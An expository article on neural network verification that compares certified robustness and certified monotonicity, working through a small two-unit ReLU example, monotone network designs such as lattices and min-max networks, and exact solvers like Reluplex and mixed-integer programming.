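# Certified robustness and certified monotonicity in neural networks: the verification techniques they share

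## The two guarantees, and one small network to test them on

In neural network verification, a branch of computer science, researchers try to prove statements about every output a trained network can produce. A verification problem consists of a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the output. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as showing that the condition holds for every input in the region. Such a proof is a *certificate*. A *verifier* is a program that searches for a certificate or for an input that breaks the condition. Research groups have compared their verifiers in a yearly competition since 2020. The latest round had 3,618 problems on networks for tasks such as image recognition, aircraft collision avoidance and the running of power grids, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*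 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

Most of this research concerns robustness, which means that small changes to an input should not change the answer. A smaller literature concerns monotonicity, which means that the output should never fall when a chosen input rises. People want robustness mostly for security and safety, and monotonicity mostly for fairness and common sense. Both are claims about infinitely many inputs, and the same few techniques prove both.

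### A network made of straight pieces

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers. Write h₀ = x for the input. Layer i then computes

zᵢ = Wᵢ hᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ and hᵢ = ReLU(zᵢ),

where training has fixed the matrix of weights Wᵢ and the vector of offsets bᵢ, and ReLU(z) = max(0, z) acts on each entry separately. The last layer usually leaves the ReLU out. Each entry with its ReLU is a *unit*. A unit is on when its input is positive, and the number passes through unchanged; it is off when its input is negative, and the result is zero. As long as no unit switches, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. When a unit switches, the slope changes and the value does not jump. The graph of a ReLU network is therefore a surface of flat pieces joined at kinks.

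Two units are enough to show most of what makes such networks hard to certify:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 1.5·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1.

| x | First unit | Second unit | f(x) | Slope | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | off | off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 0.5 | on | off | 2x | 2 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | on | on | 0.5x + 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 to 1.25 |

The true range of f is [0, 1.25], and f never decreases. For example, x could be an applicant's rescaled income and f(x) a loan score that stays flat at first, climbs steeply, then climbs more slowly. The weight of −1.5 reduces the slope but never makes it negative, because wherever the second unit is on, the first is also on and contributes a slope of 2. The oldest way of guaranteeing monotonicity, which is to forbid negative weights, would still reject this network.

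Two units have four on/off combinations, but the table lists only three. The fourth, with the first unit off and the second on, would have a slope of −1.5, but no input produces it because x would have to be both below 0 and above 0.5. A method that treats the two units as unrelated still has to allow for it.

### Local robustness

An image classifier computes one score per label and returns the label with the highest score. Let x₀ be an image and c its label. Around x₀ draw a *box*, a region in which each feature ranges independently over an interval, here the interval from ε below its value in x₀ to ε above. The margin at an input x is the lead of label c over its closest rival:

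m(x) = f_c(x) − max over j ≠ c of f_j(x).

The network is *locally robust* at x₀ if m(x) > 0 for every x in the box. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced one of the first solvers built for ReLU networks, used essentially this definition. It required every input within distance δ of x₀ to receive the same label, where distance is the largest change to any one feature. Other distances are also used, and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the choice of norm open.

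An image classifier should not relabel a small photograph of a cat as a truck when each colour value changes by one brightness step out of 255, which is too faint to see. One benchmark in the 2026 competition poses this problem for small vision transformers, using pictures of 3,072 numbers each.

When a network outputs a quantity instead of a label, robustness means that the output stays within stated limits. Ladner and colleagues describe another benchmark, from Collins Aerospace, in which a network estimates the remaining useful life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. In its robustness problems, between 2 and 16 of the readings change by 5 to 40 percent.

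### Partial monotonicity

For monotonicity the definition needs two inputs. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, divide the features into a chosen group α and the rest. The network is monotone in the group α if

f(x_α, r) ≤ f(x′_α, r) whenever x_α ≤ x′_α,

for all values x_α and x′_α of the chosen features and all values r of the rest that the input domain allows. The comparison x_α ≤ x′_α means that no chosen feature is larger on the left than on the right. Monotonicity is *partial* when α leaves some features out, as it nearly always does. If an output ought to fall as a feature rises, one flips the sign of that feature and applies the same definition.

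A loan score is the usual example. If two applicants differ only in income, the one who earns more should not score lower. Liu and colleagues make the same argument about test scores in university admissions. Wurm (2026) writes in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that regulation imposes such constraints in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support, but does not cite a rule.

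(Networks built from "monotone operators" are a different matter. There the word describes maps F for which the inner product of F(x) − F(y) with x − y is never negative. A quarter-turn of the plane satisfies that condition, and one of its two outputs falls as one of its inputs rises.)

The robustness condition compares a fixed input x₀ with one that varies, while the monotonicity condition lets both inputs vary but requires them to agree on r. Fukuda and colleagues call conditions of the second kind relational, and note that most existing verifiers target local robustness and cannot take relational conditions directly. VNN-LIB, the standard file format for verification problems, long had the same restriction. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that version 1.0 assumed a single network applied once, so comparing two runs meant first merging two copies of the network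 into one file. In version 2.0, users can list the same network twice and declare the copies equal, which also allows a verifier to reuse the bounds it has found for one copy on the other.

If f never falls when any single chosen feature rises, *from any starting point in the domain*, then it never falls when several rise together, because they can be raised one after another and no step lowers the output. Checking single features from only one starting point is not enough. An example is the function ReLU(a + b) − 3·ReLU(a + b − 1), with features a and b between 0 and 1. Starting from (0, 0), raising either feature alone to 1 takes the output from 0 to 1, but raising both to 1 takes it to −1. Liu and colleagues found the same problem on real data. They trained a two-layer network on COMPAS, a data set of recidivism risk scores in which 4 of 13 features should be monotone, and penalised downward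 slopes during training. For one person in the data, plots of each monotone feature by itself showed no violation, but changing several of them at once produced one.

### Why samples prove neither

Testing can disprove robustness with one bad input, or monotonicity with one bad pair of inputs. It can't prove either property, because however many inputs pass, the untested ones between them could still fail.

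The small network makes this concrete. Subtract from f the term

1600·ReLU(x − 0.3005) − 3200·ReLU(x − 0.301) + 1600·ReLU(x − 0.3015).

These three extra units cut a notch 0.001 wide and 0.8 deep into the graph and leave the rest unchanged. At x = 0.301 the output is now −0.198 instead of 0.602, and the slope on the way down is −1598. At 1,001 evenly spaced test points from −1 to 1, the outputs and slopes are all the same as before. The probability that a thousand random points all miss the notch is about 61 percent.

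Training seldom produces weights that steep. But real networks have more than one input, and each added input multiplies the number of cases to test. If each of the 3,072 values in a digital picture may stay the same, go up one step or go down one step, the box holds up to 3³⁰⁷² pictures, a number with 1,466 digits.

A directed search does better than random sampling. The usual method, projected gradient descent, follows the slope of the network towards a wrong answer, but failing to find one is still only weak evidence that none exists. Ladner and colleagues describe SoundnessBench, a benchmark with planted counterexamples that this kind of search has trouble finding, designed to catch verifiers that declare such problems proved. One entrant in the same competition, SobolBox, samples inputs, refines the most promising ones with a mix of global and local search, and reports a property as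 holding when the outputs it has found show no violation. These verdicts are test results rather than certificates, and SobolBox's developer describes them as "high-confidence but unsound".

### Monotonicity as a statement about slopes

There is a way to get rid of the second input. For a differentiable function on a box, Liu and colleagues state the equivalence: f is monotone in the chosen features exactly when

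∂f/∂x_k ≥ 0 at every point of the box, for every chosen feature k.

The condition now concerns a single varying input, as robustness does, but the quantity to bound is a derivative of the network instead of its output.

ReLU networks have kinks, where no derivative exists, so the equivalence has to be extended to cover them. As feature k varies with the other inputs fixed, the output of a ReLU network traces finitely many straight segments, and it never falls exactly when none of the segments slopes down. The *Jacobian* of a network is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, and the *Clarke Jacobian* extends it to the kinks, where the segments meet. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines the Clarke Jacobian as every limit of derivatives at nearby smooth points, together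 with everything in between those limits. For a single ReLU at zero this gives the interval [0, 1]. For the small network it gives [0, 2] at x = 0 and [0.5, 2] at x = 0.5. With this extension, a ReLU network f is monotone in feature k on a box exactly when no Clarke derivative with respect to k is negative anywhere inside the box. The edges of the box need no separate check, because f is continuous.

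Programs usually compute the Clarke Jacobian unit by unit with the chain rule, which can give too large a set at a kink. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is zero everywhere, but treating its two units separately at x = 0 allows any slope from −1 to 1. An oversized set can make a proof fail, but it can never make a false property look true.

A monotone network's slope must never be negative, but it can be zero. Requiring strictly positive slopes would exclude the small network, which is monotone but flat from −1 to 0. *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) treats partial monotonicity as a positivity condition on the derivative, and covers only networks whose derivatives change at a limited rate. This suits smooth activations but excludes ReLU, whose slope jumps.

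### Small regions and whole domains

The two properties differ most in the size of the region where they must hold. Researchers usually check robustness in a tiny box around one input, and monotonicity over the entire input domain. A lender gains little from knowing that the score never falls as income rises if this is guaranteed only for applicants whose features are within one percent of a particular applicant's.

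The the choice of region determines which units can switch on or off. In the small network, on the box from 0.15 to 0.35, the input of the first unit is always positive and the input of the second, x − 0.5, is always negative, so the first stays on and the second stays off. On this box f is simply 2x, with outputs from 0.3 to 0.7 and a slope of 2, and a line of arithmetic can answer any question about it. On the full interval, the first unit's input ranges from −1 to 1 and the second's from −1.5 to 0.5, so both units can be on or off. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, calls a unit *unstable* if its input can take either sign within the region, and *stable* otherwise. With n unstable units there are up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. The collision-avoidance networks in the competition, small by present standards, have 300 units each.

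The difference between the two problems is largely a matter of convention. Wurm shows that in the worst case, checking monotonicity of a ReLU network is exactly as hard as checking that its outputs stay within given intervals. People also sometimes require robustness over the whole input space, so that the outputs for any two inputs closer than ε differ by at most δ. *Reluplex* considered a global variant of robustness and found it harder than the local one because two copies of the network have twice as many ReLUs, and no small input region restricts how those ReLUs behave. Both reasons also apply to monotonicity. Monotonicity problems can be local too, and the Collins Aerospace benchmark contains some with shifts of 5 to 20 percent from a given reading.

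Monotonicity around a single input lies between the two customs. Liu and colleagues call f *individually monotone* at x if f(x̂) ≤ f(x) for every input x̂ that matches x outside the chosen features and is no higher than x on any of them. Because x is fixed, f(x) is a constant, and the question becomes whether the output can exceed it anywhere on a box. This has the same form as a robustness question, but the box is not small, because the chosen features may fall to the bottom of their range.

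An industrial project has put a version of this to work. Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026), in *veriFIRE*, examined a network that Elbit Systems uses in an airborne system for detecting wildfires. The network receives two consecutive infrared frames, b₁ and b₂, and returns its confidence that a fire has appeared in the second. The researchers planted a fire pattern t in the second frame, multiplied it by an intensity s, and required

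f(b₁, b₂ + s·t) ≥ f(b₁, b₂ + t) for every s from 1 to a set maximum.

A stronger fire signal must not lower the confidence below its starting value. The input is an image, but only one number, s, varies, and the verifiers solved every such problem in under five minutes.

This requirement compares each higher intensity only with the planted one, so it allows confidence to fall between two higher intensities. Confidences of 0.6 at the planted intensity, 0.9 at twice that and 0.7 at three times would pass, even though confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.7 as the fire gets stronger. Shi and colleagues ruled out such drops in an experiment on census data by bounding the slope. For each of 100 people, they varied one feature, such as weekly working hours, over its whole range while holding the others fixed, and checked the sign of the Clarke derivative along the entire line. This check can establish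 monotonicity in that feature for that person, but not for anyone whose other features differ. The network is monotone in the full sense only if the property holds from every starting point in the domain.

### What a verifier's answer is worth

A verifier can return one of three answers: the property is proved, a counterexample was found, or the result is inconclusive. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) encodes these as 1, −1 and 0. A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always proves a true property or finds a counterexample to a false one. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, describes completeness as the absence of false alarms, meaning that the verifier never rejects a network that satisfies the property.

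A verifier must be sound for its result to count as a certificate. Completeness is useful but not required, and it often takes a lot of computation. A program that always returned "inconclusive" would be sound but would prove nothing, so a sound verifier's practical value depends on how many true properties it can prove within the time limit.

Fast verifiers usually give up completeness by using a *relaxation*, a simpler set that contains everything a unit or network can do and, as a rule, some things it cannot. For the first unit of the small network, with input z between −1 and 1, the crudest relaxation leaves out the link between input and output and only requires the output y to lie between 0 and 1. It therefore includes the pair z = −1, y = 1, which no ReLU produces. If a condition holds for the whole relaxation, it holds for everything the unit or network can do, so the proof is sound.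 If the condition fails somewhere in the relaxation, the failure may involve behaviour that cannot occur. Fukuda and colleagues describe checking a single suspected counterexample by running it through the real network to see whether the violation occurs. If it does not, the problem is still open, and the verifier needs a tighter relaxation or a smaller region.

Every method has to determine whether, for x from −1 to 1, the small network's output f(x) stays above −0.1 and whether its slope is never negative. The first problem has the form of a robustness question, since f(x) + 0.1 can stand for the margin of the right label over its rival. The second is monotonicity. The table shows that both properties hold, since the lowest output and the lowest slope are both 0. A verifier for a network with thousands of units has no such table and must work with bounds. A lower bound on the output can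 be off by almost 0.1 and still prove the first property, but a lower bound on the slope has to be exact, because even a bound of −0.001 would not rule out a negative slope.

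## 1993 to 2017: networks whose weights force a shape

Before neural network verifiers existed, researchers guaranteed monotonicity by restricting the weights so that training could only produce monotone networks. The restriction also excluded many monotone functions, and much of the work up to 2017 went into finding constrained networks that could represent them.

### Non-negative weights

A network's output never falls as its inputs rise if none of its weights is negative and its activation is non-decreasing. For two inputs x ≤ x′, multiplying both by non-negative weights and adding the same offsets preserves their order, so W₁x + b₁ ≤ W₁x′ + b₁ in every entry. The activation also preserves the order, so h₁ ≤ h₁′, and repeating the argument layer by layer gives f(x) ≤ f(x′). The offsets can have any sign. For partial monotonicity, the first-layer weights on the unconstrained features can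 also have any sign, because those features have the same values in x and x′.

Programmers enforce the signs by training an unrestricted number v and using eᵛ or v² as the weight. *Incorporating Functional Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2009) uses exponentials, and *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) uses squares.

You, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions*, trace positive weights back to *Application of the Back Propagation Neural Network Algorithm with Monotonicity Constraints* (1993), an article by Norman Archer and Shouhong Wang. The working paper behind that article describes something closer to a verifier. Archer and Wang (1990), in *The application of monotonicity constraints to the back propagation neural network training*, allowed weights of either sign and bounded the slope of the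 network instead. They used one hidden layer of sigmoid units, whose S-shaped activation rises from 0 to 1 with a slope of at most 0.25. The slope of the output in feature j then has the same sign as

Σᵢ vᵢ wᵢⱼ sᵢ,

where wᵢⱼ is the weight from feature j to unit i, vᵢ is the weight from unit i to the output, and sᵢ is the slope of the unit's sigmoid. Where vᵢwᵢⱼ was negative, they set sᵢ to 0.25. Elsewhere they used the smallest slope the unit could have for any input with features between 0 and 1. If the total was still not negative, the network was monotone in feature j. When a training step threatened to break this condition, they reduced the learning rate for that example.

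Archer and Wang called their condition necessary and sufficient, but it is only sufficient, because all the units receive the same input and need not reach their worst slopes for the same value of that input. On the small network, where each ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1, the same calculation gives 2·0 − 1.5·1 = −1.5, which is the slope of the on/off combination that no input produces.

### The sign check and convexity

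A simpler test checks the sign of the product of the weights along each path from a chosen feature to the output. If no product is negative, the network is monotone in that feature. The small network has two paths, with products 2 and −1.5, so it fails this test even though it is monotone.

No choice of non-negative weights lets a ReLU network reproduce the small network's function. A ReLU network with only non-negative weights is convex as well as monotone, meaning that its slope never decreases along any straight line through the input space. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) explain in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that linear functions are convex, and that composing convex functions that never fall gives another such function. A convex curve can start flat and then climb, but it cannot climb and then level off, as the small network starts to do at x = 0.5.

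Any convex function g satisfies g(0.5) ≤ ½g(0) + ½g(1), but f has the values 0, 1 and 1.25 at 0, 0.5 and 1. If g stays within e of f everywhere, then 1 − e ≤ 0.625 + e, so e is at least 0.1875, which is 15 percent of the range of f. The function 0.1875 + 1.25·ReLU(x) achieves this minimum, so adding more units with non-negative weights would not reduce the error.

Activations that flatten out at the top escape this limit but may need several layers. According to Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2015), in *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables*, Daniels and Velikova found a monotone function of two features that one hidden layer with positive weights cannot fit, and concluded that D features require D hidden layers. Mikulincer and Reichman (2022), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, showed that this was too pessimistic by proving that, for units that jump from 0 to 1,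 depth 4 is enough to fit any monotone data set, though depth 2 sometimes fails. Sartor and colleagues obtained a similar result by alternating ReLU with its mirror image, −ReLU(−z).

### Maxima and minima

Sill (1997), in *Monotonic Networks*, got around convexity by replacing the activations with maxima and minima. His network computes linear functions of the input with non-negative weights and divides them into groups. Each group returns its largest value, and the network returns the smallest of the group results:

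f(x) = min over groups k of ( max over j in group k of (wₖⱼ·x + bₖⱼ) ).

The maximum or minimum of functions that never fall is again a function that never falls, so the network is monotone. The maxima make the curve bend upwards and the minimum lets it level off. Two groups reproduce the small network exactly:

f(x) = min( max(0, 2x), 0.5x + 0.75 ).

None of the slopes in this formula is negative. (Sill wrote his weights as exponentials, which can come as close to zero as one likes without reaching it.)

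He also proved that such networks can approximate any monotone function m on the unit cube whose partial derivatives are bounded. The proof uses a grid with spacing δ over the cube, and each grid point p has its own group. The group contains the constant m(p) and, for each feature d, a linear function m(p) + γ(x_d − p_d). The slope γ is steep enough that the linear function exceeds the maximum of m once x_d reaches p_d + δ.

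For any input x, let s and t be the lowest and highest corners of the grid cell that contains it. The group at t returns m(t), because none of its steep functions exceeds m(t) at x, so the network returns at most m(t). The network also returns at least m(s), because every group does. A group at a grid point above or equal to s returns at least its own constant, which is no smaller than m(s) because m is monotone. Any other grid point is a full step below x in some feature, so its group returns more than the maximum of m. The true value m(x) also lies between m(s) and m(t), so the error is at most m(t) − m(s), which shrinks to zero with δ.

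With ten features and a spacing of 0.1, the construction needs 11¹⁰ groups, about 26 billion, which is far too many to build. Sill instead trained small networks of this type to predict the ratings of 196 corporate bonds, on a scale from 1 to 16, from ten financial ratios. Averaged over 200 random splits of the data, a network with five groups of five linear functions had a test error of 3.43, compared with 4.09 for a linear model and 3.77 for the best ordinary network. Another ordinary network had an error of only 0.65 on the training bonds but 5.56 on the test bonds. Sill did not know what the ratios meant, so he took the direction of each constraint from the linear model.

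The main weakness of this design was that it was hard to train. At any given input, a single linear function determines the output, so training adjusts only that function. *Smooth Min-Max Monotonic Networks* (2024) reports that training often gets stuck for this reason and replaces the maxima and minima with smooth versions. Newer networks still build on the design, such as the one in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), which also takes a minimum over branches built from maxima.

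### Lattices

Gupta and colleagues, at Google, used a different kind of model. A *lattice* is a table of output values at grid points together with a rule for interpolating between them. For two features x and y between 0 and 1, the table has four corner values θ, and the function is

f(x, y) = (1 − x)(1 − y)θ₀₀ + x(1 − y)θ₁₀ + (1 − x)yθ₀₁ + xyθ₁₁.

The lattice's slope in x is (1 − y)(θ₁₀ − θ₀₀) + y(θ₁₁ − θ₀₁), a weighted average of two differences between neighbouring corners. The slope equals the first difference along the edge y = 0 and the second along y = 1, so it is nonnegative everywhere on the square exactly when both differences are. Comparing neighbours therefore gives the right answer for every lattice, unlike the sign check. For example, x + y − xy fails the sign check because it has a negative coefficient, but it is monotone, since its corner values are 0, 1, 1 and 1.

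The table grows exponentially with the number of features. With two grid values per feature, D features need 2ᴰ corner values and D·2ᴰ⁻¹ comparisons. For 16 features, the most that Gupta and colleagues used, that is 65,536 values and 524,288 comparisons.

A lattice with a single feature is called a *calibrator*. The small network is a calibrator with the values 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1.25 at the points −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and comparing the four pairs of neighbouring values proves it monotone. Seungil You and colleagues point out that every calibrator is a sum of ReLU units, in which each weight equals the change of slope at one grid point. The −1.5 in the small network is the change in slope from 2 to 0.5. Monotonicity is a condition on neighbouring values in the table and on running sums of weights in the ReLU form.

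Because every condition is a linear inequality in the table values, others can be added in the same way. Gupta and colleagues mention keeping the output between 0 and 1. Diminishing returns, where each further step in a feature adds no more than the step before, is another. On an evenly spaced grid it reads

θₖ₊₁ − θₖ ≤ θₖ − θₖ₋₁.

The small network satisfies this inequality from 0 to 1, where the first half step adds 1 and the second adds 0.25, but not from −1 to 1, because its output is flat at first. If the inequality is reversed, the function is convex in that feature.

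To handle more features, You and colleagues stacked small lattices into *deep lattice networks*. These networks alternate between linear layers, calibrators and groups of lattices. The linear layers have non-negative weights on the monotone inputs, and if any input to a lattice is monotone, its output becomes a monotone input to the next layer. On census data with 90 features, 4 of them monotone, the network used 70 lattices with five inputs each, whereas a single lattice over all the features would have needed 2⁹⁰ values.

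After every training step, the program moves the parameters back to the nearest values that satisfy the inequalities. For a linear layer, it sets negative weights to zero. For the lattices, it runs an iterative solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁷, so a strict certificate still requires comparing the finished table entries.

Seungil You and colleagues also showed that deep lattice networks can approximate any partially monotone function, using an interpolation rule that reproduces maxima and minima exactly. The proof does not cover the smoother rule given above, which they used in their experiments. On one task with ten monotone features, the lattice network had the smallest error of the four designs they compared, and the non-negative ReLU network had the largest. Lattice networks are still used to forecast cumulative probabilities, which by definition never fall, as in *Multi-Horizon Time Series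 Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025).

### Convexity on purpose

For some uses convexity is the aim. Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, wanted networks whose output they could minimise over the input, for example to fill in missing data or to choose the best action in reinforcement learning. An ordinary network can trap such a search in a local minimum, but every local minimum of a convex function is a global one. Each layer of their network computes

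zᵢ₊₁ = g(Wᵢzᵢ + Uᵢy + bᵢ),

where y is the input and g is a convex activation that never falls, such as ReLU. Only the weights Wᵢ between hidden layers must be non-negative. The weights Uᵢ on the input can have any sign, so the network need not be monotone: ReLU(y) + ReLU(−y) is the absolute value of y. The direct connections from the input to every layer matter here. An ordinary network can copy a value forward as ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y), but that takes a negative weight. A partial version is convex in some inputs and unrestricted in the others.

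Convexity also makes it easier to bound the output. Amos and colleagues note that minimising a ReLU version is a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and constraints. The program replaces each equation z = max(0, a) with the two inequalities z ≥ 0 and z ≥ a. The inequalities allow z to be too large, but with non-negative weights a larger z never lowers the output, so the minimum is exact. The highest output over a box lies at one of its 2ᴰ corners. *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026) uses these networks as stand-ins for other functions inside optimisation problems.

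### What the sign constraints exclude

Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* that a ReLU network with non-negative weights can neither compute nor closely approximate the maximum of two numbers, even though the maximum is both monotone and convex. On the unit square, the average error of every such network exceeds a fixed positive constant, whatever its depth or size.

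With non-negative weights, raising the inputs can switch units on but never off, and each unit that switches on adds a slope of zero or more, so no partial slope ever falls. Such a network therefore cannot compute the maximum of two features, whose slope in the first feature falls from 1 at (0.6, 0.5) to 0 at (0.7, 0.9), where both features are higher. Sill's design computes the maximum exactly, using a single group with two linear functions.

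Input-convex networks can compute the maximum of n numbers, but Bakaev and colleagues proved that they need exactly n − 1 hidden layers to do it. Without sign constraints two hidden layers are enough for any n, by a 2026 result of Brunck and colleagues that covers every continuous piecewise linear function. Bakaev and colleagues found a similar gap for functions that non-negative networks can compute. The function defined by m₀ = 0 and

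mₙ = ReLU(xₙ + mₙ₋₁)

needs n hidden layers when all weights are non-negative. For input-convex networks the gap appears with only three inputs: for every k there is a convex function that two unrestricted layers can compute and k input-convex layers cannot. These depth results concern exact computation, so a shallower network might still come close.

Nobody had these proofs in 2017, but researchers already understood the trade-off. A restricted design guaranteed monotonicity or convexity without a solver, but it narrowed the class of functions or required an unusual architecture. Amos and colleagues called their own sign constraint "somewhat restrictive". Seungil You and colleagues thought such limits could help, since a model that cannot violate a true assumption is less likely to fit noise. For an ordinary ReLU network trained without constraints, these designs offered no guarantee beyond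 the sign check. Any further guarantee would have required examining the trained function itself, and Gupta and colleagues warned that checking a nonlinear function for monotonicity "can be quite difficult".

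## From 2017: exact checking by solvers, and how hard it is

An exact verifier checks a trained network by searching for a counterexample. It collects the conditions a counterexample must meet: the input lies in the region, the equations of each layer hold, and the output breaks the property. If no set of numbers meets all these conditions, the property holds throughout the region.

Most of these conditions are linear. The region is a box, each layer computes z = Wh + b, and "the output is at most −0.1" is a linear inequality. Only the ReLUs are nonlinear, and each has two linear cases: z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z ≥ 0 and y = z. Choosing a case for every unit leaves a system of linear inequalities, which a computer can solve quickly. With n units there are up to 2ⁿ such systems.

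The small network f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 1.5·ReLU(x − 0.5) has two ReLUs, each either on or off, so there are four combinations to check. A counterexample to the claim that f(x) stays above −0.1 would have to satisfy the constraints of one combination, and none allows it. Three combinations give outputs of at least 0, and the fourth cannot occur because it requires both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5.

### Reluplex and the SMT form

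A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver looks for values that satisfy logical and arithmetic conditions together. One can encode each ReLU as an "or" between its two cases, but the solver may then have to check all 2ⁿ combinations for n ReLUs. In *Reluplex*, Guy Katz and colleagues instead made the ReLU part of the arithmetic. Each unit has an input variable z and an output variable y, connected by the condition y = max(0, z).

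Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable and repairs out-of-bounds values one at a time. Reluplex also lets a pair (z, y) temporarily violate the ReLU condition, and repairs it by changing one of the two values. It splits the problem into two branches, one with z ≤ 0 and one with z ≥ 0, only after it has repaired the same pair five times.

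The solver tightens the bounds on its variables as it works, which can make splitting unnecessary. Suppose the small network's output, 2y₁ − 1.5y₂, were at most −0.1. Since y₁ is never negative, y₂ would have to be at least 0.1/1.5, or about 0.067. A ReLU with a positive output is on, so y₂ = x − 0.5, and x is at least about 0.567. Then the first unit is on as well, and the output is 0.5x + 0.75, which is more than 1. This contradicts the assumption, so the property is proved without splitting.

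Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks were meant to replace a lookup table of more than two gigabytes. Each had 300 ReLUs, while earlier specialised tools had handled 10 to 20 hidden units. The first test had eight easy problems about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per problem. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none of them, Yices and MathSAT solved two each, and the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

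Safety properties took longer to prove. Reluplex took about 11 minutes per network to prove that the network never reports "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead, and it succeeded on all 42 networks to which the property applied. Another property limits the score of that advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks, in 2.7 hours each on average, and ran out of time on the other four. One search found an input for which a network disagreed with the lookup table. The time to prove local robustness depended strongly on the size of the box. Around one test point, a proof took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

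### One yes-or-no variable per unstable unit

A mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Industry has used such programs for decades for scheduling and planning, and good solvers exist. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used a particularly tight way of writing a ReLU in this form. Suppose the input z of a unit lies between a lower bound l < 0 and an upper bound u > 0. Add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and require

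y ≥ 0,

y ≥ z,

y ≤ u·a,

y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force y = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. The fourth becomes y ≤ z − l, which holds anyway because z is at least l. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. The third becomes y ≤ u, which holds anyway because z is at most u. The inequalities therefore allow exactly the pairs (z, y) that the ReLU produces, with a = 0 when the unit is off and a = 1 when it is on. A stable unit needs no such variable, because y = z if l ≥ 0 and y = 0 if u ≤ 0.

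In the small network, l and u are −1 and 1 for the first unit and −1.5 and 0.5 for the second. The lowest output is the solution of this program:

minimise 2y₁ − 1.5y₂ for x between −1 and 1 and a₁, a₂ in {0, 1}, where

y₁ ≥ 0, y₁ ≥ x, y₁ ≤ a₁, y₁ ≤ x + (1 − a₁),

y₂ ≥ 0, y₂ ≥ x − 0.5, y₂ ≤ 0.5a₂, y₂ ≤ x − 0.5 + 1.5(1 − a₂).

A MILP solver first lets a₁ and a₂ take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. Its minimum is −0.375, at x = 0 with a₂ = 0.5 and y₂ = 0.25. No input of the real network behaves like this, and the bound is too low to prove that the output stays above −0.1. The solver therefore splits on a₂. With a₂ = 0 the second unit is off, y₂ is 0, and the lowest value is 0. With a₂ = 1 the second unit is on, x is at least 0.5, and the lowest value is 1. The minimum is therefore exactly 0, and the network reaches it at x = 0. (Newer verifiers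 split in the same way but compute the bounds differently.)

The proof is guaranteed only if l and u are valid bounds. If the upper bound for the second unit had been set to 0.2 instead of 0.5, the program would have excluded every x above 0.7, and the solver would have reported a highest output of 1.1 instead of 1.25. Bounds that are too wide still give the correct answer, but they slow the search. With bounds of −10 and 10 for the second unit, the minimum is still 0, but the solver's first lower bound on it is −7.125 instead of −0.375.

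Tjeng and colleagues measured how much tight bounds speed up checking. They first computed each unit's bounds, l and u, with quick interval arithmetic, then solved a linear program for a tighter bound only where the unit's state was still undetermined. On a network for handwritten digits, checking one image took 3.5 seconds on average. The average rose to 77 minutes when they replaced l and u with −M and M, where M is the larger of |l| and |u|.

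That network had 4,804 ReLUs, and the solver reached a definite answer for every image in the test set. For 4.38 percent of the images, the network mislabeled either the original or a version with each pixel changed by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The solver proved that the rest had no such mislabeled version. Projected gradient descent had found wrong labels for only 4.11 percent, and the best earlier certificates had shown only that the figure was at most 5.82 percent. Tjeng and colleagues also estimated that their method was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex, although they took the Reluplex times from another group's paper.

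The largest network tested had 107,496 units and classified small colour photographs. The solver reached its time limit on only 0.31 percent of the photographs. However, the network mislabelled 73 percent of the unaltered test photographs.

### Checking an output is co-NP-complete

Both solvers can take exponential time, and there is good reason to think every exact method can. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the instance's length. It is in NP if every instance with the answer "yes" has short evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, and in co-NP if every instance with the answer "no" has such evidence. A problem in NP or co-NP is *complete* for that class if every instance of every other problem in the class can be rewritten in polynomial time as an instance of it with the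 same answer. A polynomial-time algorithm for any of these complete problems would mean that P = NP, which few computer scientists expect.

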